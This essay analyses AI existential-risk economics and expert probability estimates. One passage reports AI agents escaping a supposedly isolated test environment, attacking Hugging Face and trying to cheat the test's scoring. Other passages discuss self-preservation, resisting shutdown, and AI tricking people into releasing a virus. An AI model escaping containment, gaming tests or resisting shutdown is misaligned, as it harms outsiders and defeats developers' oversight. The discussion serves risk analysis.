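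Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley make a similar case in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?: Longtermism's Limited Role*. (Longtermism is the view that affecting the far future is one of the most important things people can do.) The economist Charles Jones reports in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025) that they found standard cost-benefit analysis can justify spending large sums to reduce existential risk without giving any weight to future generations.

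Ordinary cost-benefit analysis also limits what the government should spend, in this case to $3.4 trillion. If it instead counted Bostrom's 10¹⁶ lives at $10 million each, the same 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk would be worth about a million times the world's yearly output, and no real budget would be too large. A politician can therefore use ordinary cost-benefit analysis to defend spending billions on AI safety, even to voters who care nothing about the year 3000, but not to defend unlimited spending.

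### How much to spend on AI safety

Jones tried to calculate the right amount to pay. He is on leave from Stanford and works at Anthropic, according to Platypus Economics, though he wrote his papers on AI risk before he moved there.

Jones starts from the Covid-19 pandemic. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP, mostly by working and shopping less, in response to a disease that killed about 0.3% of those at risk. If AI is at least as dangerous, similar spending might be reasonable. Jones admits there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount for Covid, so he builds a model.

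In the model, a typical person divides her income between consumption and safety for ten years, then faces a one-time risk that AI kills everyone. She should spend on safety until another dollar spent on it would do her no more good than a dollar of consumption. This is the same comparison of d × L with C, applied to each dollar, where L is the value of the rest of her life.

Jones uses a shortcut to estimate what share of consumption to spend on safety, which is to multiply three numbers. The first is how strongly the risk responds to spending. He suggests 0.01, meaning that spending 1% more lowers the risk by 0.01% of its current level. The second is the risk, which he puts at 1%, well below the median answer in a large survey of AI researchers. The third is the value of a life in years of consumption. An American consumes about $56,000 a year, so a life valued at $10 million is worth about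 180 years of consumption. The product is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8% of consumption.

The full model assumes that no amount of money can remove more than half of the 1% risk, that spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of what can be removed, and that future generations count for nothing. Jones finds that people should spend 15.8% of GDP on safety every year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The figure falls to 8.3% if the risk starts at 0.5%, or to 5.9% if money can remove only a fifth of the risk. He also ran the model ten million times with randomly chosen inputs. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP but was zero in a third of the runs.

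#### A problem with the units

These percentages appear to be much too high on Jones's own assumptions. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years comes to about 1.6 years of GDP. Jones calculates that removing all of the removable risk is worth only 0.6 of a year's GDP, so removing two-thirds of it, as this spending does, is worth 0.4.

The cause seems to be mismatched units in his March 2025 working paper. He measures the value of life in years of consumption but treats ten years of income as one unit, which makes the benefit ten times too large relative to the cost. When both are measured in years, the first dollar of safety spending buys about 42 cents' worth of protection, and the best amount to spend is nothing. The shortcut needs the same correction, which reduces its result from 1.8% to 0.18%, still around $50 billion a year for the United States.

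The two corrected answers differ because they rest on different guesses about d. In the full model, safety spending is so ineffective from the first dollar that a year of everybody's income removes only a quarter of the total risk. The shortcut assumes that the first few billion dollars do far more good than later ones, as they would if researchers had a list of cheap, promising projects and too little money to try them. If 1% of a single year's GDP could remove a tenth of the 1% risk, it would be worth about twelve times its cost at Jones's value of life. Nobody has measured how much risk a dollar of AI safety work removes, though the answer depends on this more than on anything else in the model.

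Counting future people can also make some spending worthwhile. In one variation, Jones adds a single future generation the size of the present one, which triples the value of preventing extinction. Even with ineffective spending and corrected units, the first dollar then buys about $1.27 of protection.

### How much risk to accept for faster growth

In *The AI Dilemma: Growth versus Existential Risk* (2024), Jones had instead asked how large a risk of human extinction people should accept from AI that would make the economy grow by 10% a year.

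Platypus Economics works through an example in which, every year for 40 years, there is a 1% risk that everyone dies. Anyone who survives is about 45 times richer, but there is a one in three chance that nobody survives. Whether this is a good bet depends on how much being 45 times richer is worth.

Economists often assume *log utility*, which means that each doubling of a person's consumption adds the same amount to her well-being, however rich she already is, so growth keeps improving life without limit. In slides that summarise the paper, Jones (2025) reports that people with log utility would accept a 33% risk of extinction. If extra consumption loses its value faster, people would accept 2% or less. For example, if each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, all future doublings together, including the first, can never add more than twice what the first one did. A person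 who is already comfortable then has little to gain by risking her life for them.

If AI also brought medical progress that halved the death rate, even people who care little for extra consumption would accept a 25% risk from AI. Jones reasons that it makes no difference to people whether they die of cancer or of AI, so only their total risk of death matters.

That is reasonable for someone who cares only about her own survival. But if a quarter of the population dies of cancer, the other three-quarters can still have children, which is impossible after extinction. The economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner (2026) point out in *The Economics of p(doom)* that people may accept a risk of their own death more readily than humanity should accept a risk of extinction, because births can make up for individual deaths.

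#### Growiec and Prettner's limits

Growiec and Prettner imagine a planner who decides on humanity's behalf. Without an AI takeover, consumption grows by 1.75% a year and AI poses no threat to survival. In their main example, letting AI take over economic and political decisions raises growth to 30% a year, because slow human decision-makers no longer hold the economy back. But the AI may have the wrong goals, in which case everyone dies at once. The planner should accept the takeover if the welfare it would bring, multiplied by the probability of surviving, is greater than the welfare without a takeover.

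Unlike Jones's typical person, this planner counts all future years, but gives each year about 3% less weight than the one before. The largest risk worth accepting depends greatly on how fast extra consumption loses value.

| What each doubling of consumption adds, compared with the previous doubling | Largest risk of immediate extinction worth accepting |
|---|---|
| 123% | Anything short of certainty |
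| 100% (log utility) | 45% |
| 71% | 0.28% |
| 50% | 0.001% |

Growiec and Prettner think the 71% row is realistic, because most studies of how people behave find that extra consumption loses value faster than log utility implies. They conclude that humanity should probably not build such an AI unless it is almost completely safe.

The 3% discount also has a large effect. On the same assumptions, the planner would accept an AI that was certain to kill everyone, as long as the deaths came at least 196 years from now. By then the discount reduces the weight of all later welfare to about 0.28% of what it would be today. Anyone who thinks people born in two centuries matter as much as people alive now should reject that trade and this way of discounting.

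The lowest limits also depend on where consumption starts. The published figures fit a world in which people today consume about 47,000 times subsistence, which looks like yearly consumption in dollars with subsistence set at one dollar. People that far above subsistence already have nearly all the well-being that consumption can provide, so growth would add almost none. If subsistence costs $1,000 a year instead, the same equations give limits of about 9% rather than 0.28%, and about 1.2% rather than 0.001%. The 1.2% limit is close to what Jones found. Faster-diminishing returns still make people much more cautious, but "almost completely safe" is too strong a conclusion to draw from the model.

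Growiec and Prettner also ask what share of consumption the planner would give up each year, forever, to remove the risk from an AI that will take over anyway. They use log utility, which they consider cautious because the planner would pay even more if the value of extra consumption fell faster as consumption rose. The planner would give up 87.5% of consumption to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction.

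In their low-risk case, the AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone immediately and a 1% chance of doing so after 50 years. The planner would still give up 25% of consumption with the same growth and discount rates, and more than 10% with any of the rates they try. They connect this case with the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who is among the least worried experts. But they list his estimate of the overall risk as below 0.01%, about 200 times lower than the risk in their calculation. The figures differ because their calculation starts after AI has taken over, and LeCun thinks a takeover is very unlikely.

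They conclude from these results that the world spends far too little on AI safety. This doesn't follow directly, because the planner would give up a quarter of consumption only to eliminate the risk entirely. A programme that removed a hundredth of the risk would be worth roughly a hundredth as much, and their model contains no estimate of how much any programme can reduce the risk.

### If the risk is ten or a hundred times lower

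A sceptic might accept all of this reasoning but put the risk at 0.1% or 0.01% instead of 1%. The table shows how the main results change at these lower risks. The corrected shortcut and the smaller payments in Growiec and Prettner's case come from putting the lower risks into the original equations.

| | Risk of 1% | Risk of 0.1% | Risk of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to each American of removing the whole risk | $100,000 | $10,000 | $1,000 |
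| Jones's full model, as published: yearly spending | 15.8% of GDP | Nothing | Nothing |
| Jones's shortcut, with corrected units: yearly spending | 0.18% | 0.018% | 0.0018% |
| Growiec and Prettner, with an equal risk after 50 years: yearly payment to remove both | 25% of consumption | 2.8% | 0.3% |
| Growiec and Prettner's 0.28% limit: accept the takeover? | No | Yes | Yes |

Jones's recommendation to spend heavily no longer holds if the risk is ten times smaller, with or without the correction. If the first dollars are as ineffective as he assumes in the full model, they are not worth spending on a risk of 0.1%. The shortcut recommends less spending as the risk falls, but never zero, because it assumes that the first dollars are very effective. At a risk of 0.01%, it still recommends about $500 million a year for the United States.

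The advice not to build the AI is also sensitive to the assumptions. Someone who uses the 0.28% limit should refuse a 1% risk but accept a 0.1% risk, so people who use that limit but disagree about the probability may also disagree about whether to go ahead. A planner with log utility accepts all three risks, while one who uses the strictest limit in the earlier table refuses them all.

Bostrom's conclusion barely depends on the baseline risk. Removing a 0.01% risk of losing 10¹⁶ lives would save 10¹² lives in expectation, more than a hundred times the number of people now alive. His figures depend on how dangerous later centuries are, which we can't determine from a low estimate of the risk from AI this century.

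The case based on present lives weakens in proportion as the risk gets smaller, but it starts from a very high level. A programme that removed a tenth of a 0.01% risk would be worth $100 to every American, or $34 billion in total. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that the whole world spent about $50 million on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020, and the figure has surely grown since. A $50 million programme would be worth its cost to Americans alone if it removed about one part in 7,000 of the 0.01% risk.

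## What the probability estimates for AI catastrophe rest on

A 1% risk of AI catastrophe can justify spending that a 0.01% risk cannot, and experts' estimates differ by much more than that. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, with Yann LeCun, who thinks it is effectively zero. Most people who have given a number fall in between, and many of them would say the catastrophe probably won't happen. Knowing what question they were answering and what evidence they had helps to interpret that "probably".

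### The surveys

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. For the latest round, in December 2024, it emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published the year before at one of six leading venues, such as the NeurIPS conference. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian article on the results, 2,052 people replied, and 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake. AI Impacts published the results in September 2026, 21 months after the survey.

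The researchers estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median answer was 10% and their mean was 18.3%. AI Impacts also pooled 1,489 people's answers to three versions of the question. Of these people, 51% gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. But a quarter of the researchers answered 1% or less, according to figures in Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* He says that an outsider can usually trust an expert consensus, but that there isn't one here.

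*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that in 2023 the median answer to the same question was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The median therefore doubled while the mean rose by only two points. People like round numbers, so a fairly small shift in opinion can move the median from 5% to 10%. Something similar happened in the 2022 round, for which Grace (2022), one of the survey's authors, reported a median of 5% for extinction from AI in general but 10% for an existential catastrophe caused by humans failing to control AI. Oddly, the more specific danger got the higher number. Grace's explanation was that different people had answered the two questions, and that the median lay close to the divide between 5% and 10%.

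Nine in ten of the people AI Impacts contacted did not reply. In the most extreme case, where all of them would have answered zero, only about 4% of the people invited think the risk is 10% or more. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, turned down an earlier invitation because he thought many of the questions assumed a doomer's perspective, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. On the other hand, the survey probably reached too few researchers at the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to. Grace, who led the survey, complains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have made people underrate its methods. But she told New Scientist that a general belief in a "non-minuscule risk" was more telling than the exact figure, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI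 ‘superintelligence’ would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim*.

In late 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute tried a more demanding method, a months-long tournament in which AI experts and "superforecasters" (specialists in forecasting) estimated various risks to humanity and earned money for persuading one another. Few changed their minds. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor call it the best exercise of its kind but don't trust the results.

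| Who answered | When | Event | Deadline | Median | Middle half of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, AI Impacts | December 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None | 10% | 1% to 25% |
| AI experts, tournament | Late 2022 | Extinction from AI | 2100 | 3% | 0.25% to 12% |
| Superforecasters, tournament | Late 2022 | Extinction from AI | 2100 | 0.38% | Near 0% to 1% |

The tournament is now four years old, and its participants made their estimates before most of the recent progress in AI.

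### What counts, and by when

Some alarming estimates are for much smaller disasters. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10% probability of catastrophic outcomes by 2030 under business as usual. But the study's examples of a catastrophic outcome are a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, so Amodei's botnet would count as one.

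In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked about an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of the world's population, according to Insider.gr's Greek summary of a Bloomberg article. Bloomberg's answer to whether AI will kill us all is "probably not", though it considers the odds worryingly high. A tenth of the population is over 800 million people, but *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that even billions of deaths would not amount to extinction if anyone survived. The AI Impacts question is also broader than extinction, because it includes permanent disempowerment.

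Small differences in wording can also change the answer a great deal. In the 2024 survey, researchers saw an even chance by 2042 of machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people. When AI Impacts asked them when every occupation could be automated, which sounds like nearly the same question, the date was 2098. AI Impacts is not sure why the gap is so large. Since wording can shift a date by 56 years, the difference between risk estimates of 5% and 10% deserves little weight.

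The deadline attached to an estimate matters just as much. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance that AI causes human extinction at more than 10% "within the next decade". The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports this correctly in the body, but the summary at the top changes it to "this decade", which shortens the period from ten years to about four. A 10% risk every ten years would add up to about 54% by 2100, so Hubinger may be far more worried than a survey respondent who wrote 10% with no deadline. But the two could agree if he expects the danger to be mostly over in ten years.

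A few other insiders have given higher numbers. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the risk at about 50% but sets no deadline, according to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). The same article mentions a report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI puts it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. That condition makes his number close to a baseline risk, p, and so unusually useful. Most survey answers have no such condition. A commenter on Hanania's essay suspects that some optimists are counting on governments to ban or restrict the technology. If so, their low numbers are not an argument against restricting it.

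Irving compared the risk to a coin toss in a series of interviews by the non-profit Palisade Research. In the same series, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said it was at least 10%, which he called an absurdly high number. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and admits they are not a representative sample. Some experts won't give a figure. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon.

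Surveying people who are already worried about AI can easily produce a high average. Attendees at a public event on AI risk at Harvard answered a version of the AI Impacts question, and their median was around 50%. The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050. Three mathematics professors at the same university in Gothenburg said 60–80%, others thought the risk was low, and a third group said that nobody knows enough to make an estimate, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*.

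*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes asking 241 AI models from 33 developers the same question. Their estimate matches the human median of 10%, but this is weak confirmation because the models learned from human writing, probably including articles about these surveys.

### Why the experts disagree

To find out why the estimates differ so much, Field emailed 1,090 people with training or experience in machine learning, and 111 took part. Two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% (only about ten people) were AI safety researchers. They rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), before and after reading a short passage about AI. The table shows some of the ratings they gave before reading it. In the survey, AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that is better at scientific research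 than the best human scientists.

| Statement | Share who agree | Safety researchers' mean | Academics' mean | Industry mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
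| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Field found that the answers formed two clusters. People who think of AI as a controllable tool tend to believe that future systems will have no goals of their own, that humans can switch them off, and that others exaggerate the risks. People who think of it as an uncontrollable agent expect advanced systems to try to preserve themselves and give safety research higher priority.

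On average, safety researchers are only slightly more inclined than academics to expect AI to have self-preservation drives, but they are far more doubtful that humans could always turn off a misbehaving system. The larger disagreement, about shutdown, is easier to investigate because researchers can test whether particular systems evade or resist control.

Field also found that the least worried participants knew least about AI safety. Of all participants, 63% knew no more than the name of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. (He writes in the abstract that only 21% had heard of it, which doesn't fit his table.) He thinks this ignorance affects how people judge the risk, but the effect could easily run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason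 to read about safety. Most of the safety researchers also came from one fellowship programme, which Field belonged to, so the gap between them and everyone else may be larger in his sample than elsewhere.

There is more agreement than the range of estimates, from 0% to 99%, suggests. If 77% think technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% think those risks are overstated, at least 20% must think the risks are overstated but still warrant researchers' concern.

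### The case against the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor reissued their 2024 essay in October 2026 because they thought p(doom) was driving public debate more than ever and that the new estimates were no more rigorous than the old ones. They say there are only three ways to persuade a sceptic of a probability, and that all three fail for AI catastrophe.

One way to estimate a probability is to count past cases. An insurer can estimate a driver's chance of an accident from the records of similar drivers, who form a *reference class*. People have suggested animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes for AI catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor object that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

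Another way to estimate the risk is to work it out from a reliable theory, as physicists can for an asteroid. The risk from AI depends on future technology and how people will govern it, and nobody has a dependable model of either. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates calculated a risk of about 1.6% from a chain of conditional probabilities, but he warned that averages can mislead when the inputs are uncertain by several orders of magnitude. A calculation like this lets other people see where they disagree, but somebody still has to guess the inputs.

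The remaining basis for an estimate is personal judgment. A forecaster can't show how she reached her number, but she might point to a good record on other questions. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that skill at predicting elections may not carry over to AI, and that a forecaster can have a good record even if she habitually exaggerates very small risks. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. They calculate that showing which is better would take roughly a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and a trillion under another.

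The second forecaster's habit of giving 1% to far less likely events is easier to detect than Narayanan and Kapoor's example suggests. Their two forecasters answer different sets of questions, and in 99% of cases the true probability is above 1%, where the two behave identically. Suppose someone instead asks the second forecaster about 300 unrelated events that each have a one-in-a-million chance. She says 1% every time, which implies that about three will happen. If her estimates were right, the chance of none happening would be less than 5%. A tournament of very improbable events could therefore reveal her habit quite quickly. But it would show only that she exaggerates the probability of the kinds of rare events in the tournament, so Narayanan and Kapoor's point about elections still stands.

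They also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. One popular scoring rule infinitely penalises anyone who gives a 0% chance to something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to round up. They deliberately leave out reasons why the estimates might be too low, because they think the burden of proof is on people who want to restrict AI.

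Narayanan and Kapoor's strongest evidence may be the explanations that forecasters gave in the 2022 tournament. Some imagined AI persuading the operators of critical systems to hand over control. Others thought it might look for resources in space and leave the Earth alone. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to such speculation, but they see no reason in it to trust a forecaster's hunch over anyone else's. They accept forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises one of the Forecasting Research Institute's panels, but they prefer forecasts that people can check within a few years, such as forecasts of AI's effects on the economy.

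### Deciding without a number

The best reply is that a government which refuses to name a probability still has to decide what to do, and its decision may imply one. If a life is valued at $10 million, a $34 billion programme that removed a tenth of the extinction risk would break even at a risk of 0.01%, counting only American lives. A government that rejects the programme because the benefit is too small is acting as if the risk were below 0.01%, even if its officials all think such numbers are meaningless.

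The reply has limits because the officials might refuse for reasons other than a low p. They might think the risk is high but doubt that the programme would remove a tenth of it, so the refusal may reflect their opinion of d rather than p. They might also be unable to justify the expense to taxpayers, or be following one of the decision rules that need no probability. Even so, it is often easier to say whether a risk is above or below a threshold than to estimate it. Someone who has no idea whether the right figure is 1% or 20% can still be confident that it is more than 0.01%.

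Narayanan and Kapoor make such judgments themselves. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, once called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. They comment that this is about a thousand times too high for the label, which implies that a techno-optimist would put the risk at around 0.015%. They also claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, which would make d negative, but they leave the argument for this to a later essay. One reader replied that people who distrust all the forecasts can't be confident about this one either.

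They recommend policies that would do some good even if the risk were negligible. The same reader thought governments should also check whether a policy would help if the risk were high. That seems right, because a policy can do some good in other ways and still do very little about the danger.

### What could change someone's mind

Suppose an incident is three times as likely in a world heading for an AI catastrophe as in one that isn't. After it happens, someone who had put the probability of catastrophe at 5% should raise it to about 14%, while someone who had put it at one in a million should raise it to about three in a million. Both would be responding correctly to the same evidence, but they would still disagree almost as much as before.

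The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is probably the most discussed evidence so far. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills in what was meant to be an isolated environment. The agents escaped and attacked Hugging Face without OpenAI's researchers knowing. OpenAI invited two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. According to SMARTmania, they found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored so that they could cheat.

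The incident shows that AI agents can escape from an environment their developer thought was secure, work together in large numbers, and harm outsiders while pursuing a goal in a way nobody wanted. It should worry anyone who assumed that developers would notice bad behaviour in time to stop it. Other developers soon disclosed similar incidents.

The incident should raise a person's credence in an AI catastrophe somewhat, because such incidents are more likely if AI is hard to control. But it does not show that the agents wanted power or meant to hurt anyone. They were trying to do well on a test. Breaking into a company's computers is also very far from killing eight billion people, or from keeping control of the world after humans notice and fight back. Someone who thinks of AI as a tool can say that the tool was badly designed and the test badly secured. The incident would be stronger evidence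 if the agents had tried to stay hidden after the test or had resisted attempts to shut them down. Credence should fall if developers built several generations of much more capable agents that never did such things, even when experts tried hard to provoke them.

#### How AI could kill everyone

Evidence about control does not show how an uncontrollable AI would kill everyone. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* places a heavy burden of proof on anyone who argues that AI would cause human extinction, because people are spread all over the world and some depend much less than others on modern infrastructure. The argument has to show more than the collapse of civilisation.

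The usual suggestion for how AI could cause a catastrophe is an engineered plague. Eric Xing, who has doctorates in microbiology and computer science, told Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that making one is like building with Lego without instructions. The order of the steps, the temperature and the environment all have to be right. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project answers that people already ask AI which laboratory experiments to run, so a much more intelligent system could trick somebody into making and releasing a virus. Nate Soares thinks it might use an automated laboratory instead.

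Xing describes how hard the work is for people now, while Larsen and Soares imagine a system much better at it than people are. Neither side can prove its case by describing a scenario. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects that scientific claims have to be falsifiable, and nobody can run an experiment on human extinction. But people can test some of the steps in these scenarios. In a 2024 study by the research organisation RAND, teams of researchers played terrorists planning a biological attack, and having a language model made little difference to how well they did. That was evidence against one of the steps at the time, but it is weak evidence about the far more capable models of 2026. Repeating the study with each new generation of models would show whether the result is changing.

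These doubts about plagues apply mainly to extinction. AI systems could also come to run the economy and the armed forces, with humans permanently unable to regain control. That disaster would not require an AI to reach people on every remote island, so someone who thinks extinction is almost impossible may still assign a substantial probability to an AI catastrophe.

#### Asking insurers

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to estimate probabilities that goes beyond asking experts for a number. Carpenter and colleagues worry that analysts can't assign a probability to a disaster nobody has imagined, and that people tend to infer future dangers only from past ones. In their proposal, one group first writes detailed stories of possible AI catastrophes, including their causes and what might limit the damage. Insurance underwriters, working independently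 of the writers, then estimate how probable each story is and how much damage it would do. Finally, decision-makers combine the results, and the groups repeat the process as they learn more.

The model behind the proposal comes from insurance. If N disasters happen in some period and the losses from them are Z₁, Z₂ and so on, the total loss is:

X = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N

Both the number of disasters and the size of each loss are uncertain. In an invented example, if one kind of AI-driven cyberattack happened once every 50 years on average and cost $200 billion each time, the expected loss would be $4 billion a year. A government could compare that with the cost of better defences.

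The United States already asks insurers to estimate what they would have to pay after disasters that have never happened. In one official exercise, a car bomb in Atlanta spreads 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium on a Tuesday morning, and the instructions specify the street corner, the wind and the affected neighbourhoods.

But that exercise estimates only the cost of the attack, so it is a precedent for only half of the underwriters' job. The other half is estimating the probability, which Narayanan and Kapoor say nobody can do. Underwriters learn to price ordinary risks partly because they lose money when they are wrong, but no insurer will ever pay a claim for human extinction. Carpenter and colleagues admit that their method can't remove the deepest uncertainty. It looks most promising for large disasters that some people would survive and could insure against in future, such as Amodei's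 botnet. For extinction, its main benefit would be to make people spell out each step of a scenario before they give it a probability.

### How unlikely is "probably not"?

In this debate, "probably not" usually means a probability much closer to 5% than to 40% or one in a million. The median estimates range from 0.38% for the superforecasters to 10% for the AI researchers, and even 0.38% is about 3,800 times one in a million. A minority of people who say "probably not" mean something like 40%.

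Hardly anyone openly defends a one-in-a-million probability of AI catastrophe. LeCun's estimate of less than 0.01% is compatible with that figure but doesn't commit him to it. Some of the most sceptical superforecasters may hold an estimate that low. They would need very good grounds for it, because someone who makes a million independent claims with that much confidence should expect to be wrong only once. Astronomers can be that confident about some asteroids because they can calculate the orbits. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that nobody has a method for estimating the risk from AI counts against an estimate of one in a million as much as against one of 10%.

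The 5% figure is roughly where informed opinion lies, not a measurement, and on the evidence available it could be wrong by a factor of ten or more in either direction. How much that matters depends on the decision. A $34 billion programme that removed a tenth of the risk would be worth about 40 times its cost to Americans if the risk is 0.4%, and 1,000 times its cost if it is 10%, so they should pay for it either way. If halting AI development for years also removed a tenth of the risk, but cost Americans $5 trillion in lost growth and delayed cures, it would be worth doing at 10%, where the benefit is $34 trillion, but not at 0.4%, where it is about $1.4 trillion.

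## Why the risk that looks most important tends to be overrated

The probability of an AI catastrophe could be ten times higher or lower than the best estimate, and the same is true of some other dangers. People who set priorities have to compare many rough estimates like these, and they naturally act on the largest, which is usually too high even if whoever made the estimates was careful and unbiased.

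### Ten equal risks

A foundation asks its analysts how many lives it would save by spending £1 million on each of ten risks. The true answer is 100 in every case. The analysts don't lean towards high or low numbers, but their methods are rough, and their errors have a standard deviation of 30 lives, so about two-thirds of their estimates should fall between 70 and 130. They report:

71, 118, 94, 103, 62, 146, 109, 88, 127, 82

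These average exactly 100. But the foundation picks the sixth risk because it has the highest number, so it expects to save 146 lives and saves only 100.

The figures are invented but typical. If the foundation repeated the exercise many times, its highest estimate would average about 146. The average would be about 125 with three risks and about 161 with thirty, because a longer list gives more chances for a large overestimate.

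The decision analysts Smith and Winkler named this problem in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). It is milder when one option is much better than the rest. In *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007), they consider three options whose true values are one standard deviation of estimation error apart. Someone who picks the option with the highest estimate finds the best one 73% of the time, and overestimates the value of her choice by 0.54 standard deviations on average. If the true values are three standard deviations apart, she almost always finds the best option, and the average overestimate falls to 0.07.

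Estimates of extinction risks are more likely to be wrong by a factor of ten than by 30 lives. If ten risks are equally important and the estimates are typically too high or too low by a factor of ten, the risk that ranks first will usually look about 35 times as important as it is.

The curse can also lead people to choose the wrong option. Suppose the foundation is considering ten well-studied health projects that would each save 100 lives and ten speculative projects that would each save 50. The errors in its estimates have a standard deviation of 10 lives for the health projects and 60 for the speculative ones. On average, the best-looking health project has an estimate of 115 and the best-looking speculative project has one of 142. The foundation will usually choose a speculative project and save half as many lives as it could have. In a discussion of *The Optimizer’s Curse and Wrong-Way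 Reductions* on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter worries about this kind of mistake because the value of AI safety research is much less certain than the short-term benefit of giving poor people cash.

### Karnofsky's adjustment

Most people would trust a restaurant with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 stars over one with three reviews averaging 5. GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), by co-founder Holden Karnofsky, uses this example. It also describes how the website BeerAdvocate ranks beers by adding ten imaginary reviews to each one, all at the site's average of 3.66 stars. Under that rule, three five-star reviews give a score of only 3.97, while 200 reviews averaging 4.75 give 4.70.

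Karnofsky thinks donors should treat estimates of how much good a charity does in the same way. They already have some idea of how much good such projects usually do, which statisticians call a *prior*, and they should combine it with the new estimate. If the prior and the errors in the estimate both follow a normal distribution (the familiar bell curve), the adjusted value is:

(m/v + x/e) / (1/v + 1/e)

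Here m is the average value they expected beforehand, v is the variance around it (the standard deviation squared), x is the new estimate, and e is the variance of its error. The formula is a weighted average of m and x that gives each less weight the more uncertain it is.

In Karnofsky's example, the prior has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and somebody then estimates that an action is worth 10.

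| Standard deviation of the error | Adjusted value |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 |
| 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.1 |

A precise estimate survives almost intact, but a very rough one hardly changes what the person already believed.

Suppose a claim of X is so rough that the true value could easily be zero or twice X. Its error then has a standard deviation of about X, and the adjusted value is X / (X² + 1). A claim of 10 is worth about 0.1 and a claim of 1,000 about 0.001, so the more extravagant claim counts for less.

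People often try to be cautious by assuming a 99.99% chance that a claim is worthless, and so counting only 0.01% of its claimed value. Karnofsky objects that this isn't nearly cautious enough. A claimed value of one million would still count as 100, whereas his formula values it at one-millionth. He offers the formula as an answer to Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger makes a very improbable promise of a vast reward.

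The adjustment also leads the foundation to choose the health project instead of the speculative one. The true values of its twenty projects average 75 lives, with a standard deviation of 25. If the foundation uses those figures as its prior, the health project's estimate falls only from 115 to 110, while the speculative project's falls from 142 to 85.

Dario Amodei worked out the mathematics for Karnofsky in 2011. Neither wanted donors to apply the formula to real charities. Karnofsky thinks people can rarely put reasonable numbers on their priors, and he uses the result mainly to defend his preference for well-supported estimates over larger but weakly supported ones.

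It is less obvious how the adjustment applies to extinction. The mugger's reward may be imaginary, but nobody doubts that about eight billion people are alive. When someone estimates how many of them a programme would save, most of the error is in d, the reduction in risk. She should therefore shrink her estimate of d towards what she would otherwise have believed, and the size of the population is no reason to shrink it further.

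### If the prior is wrong

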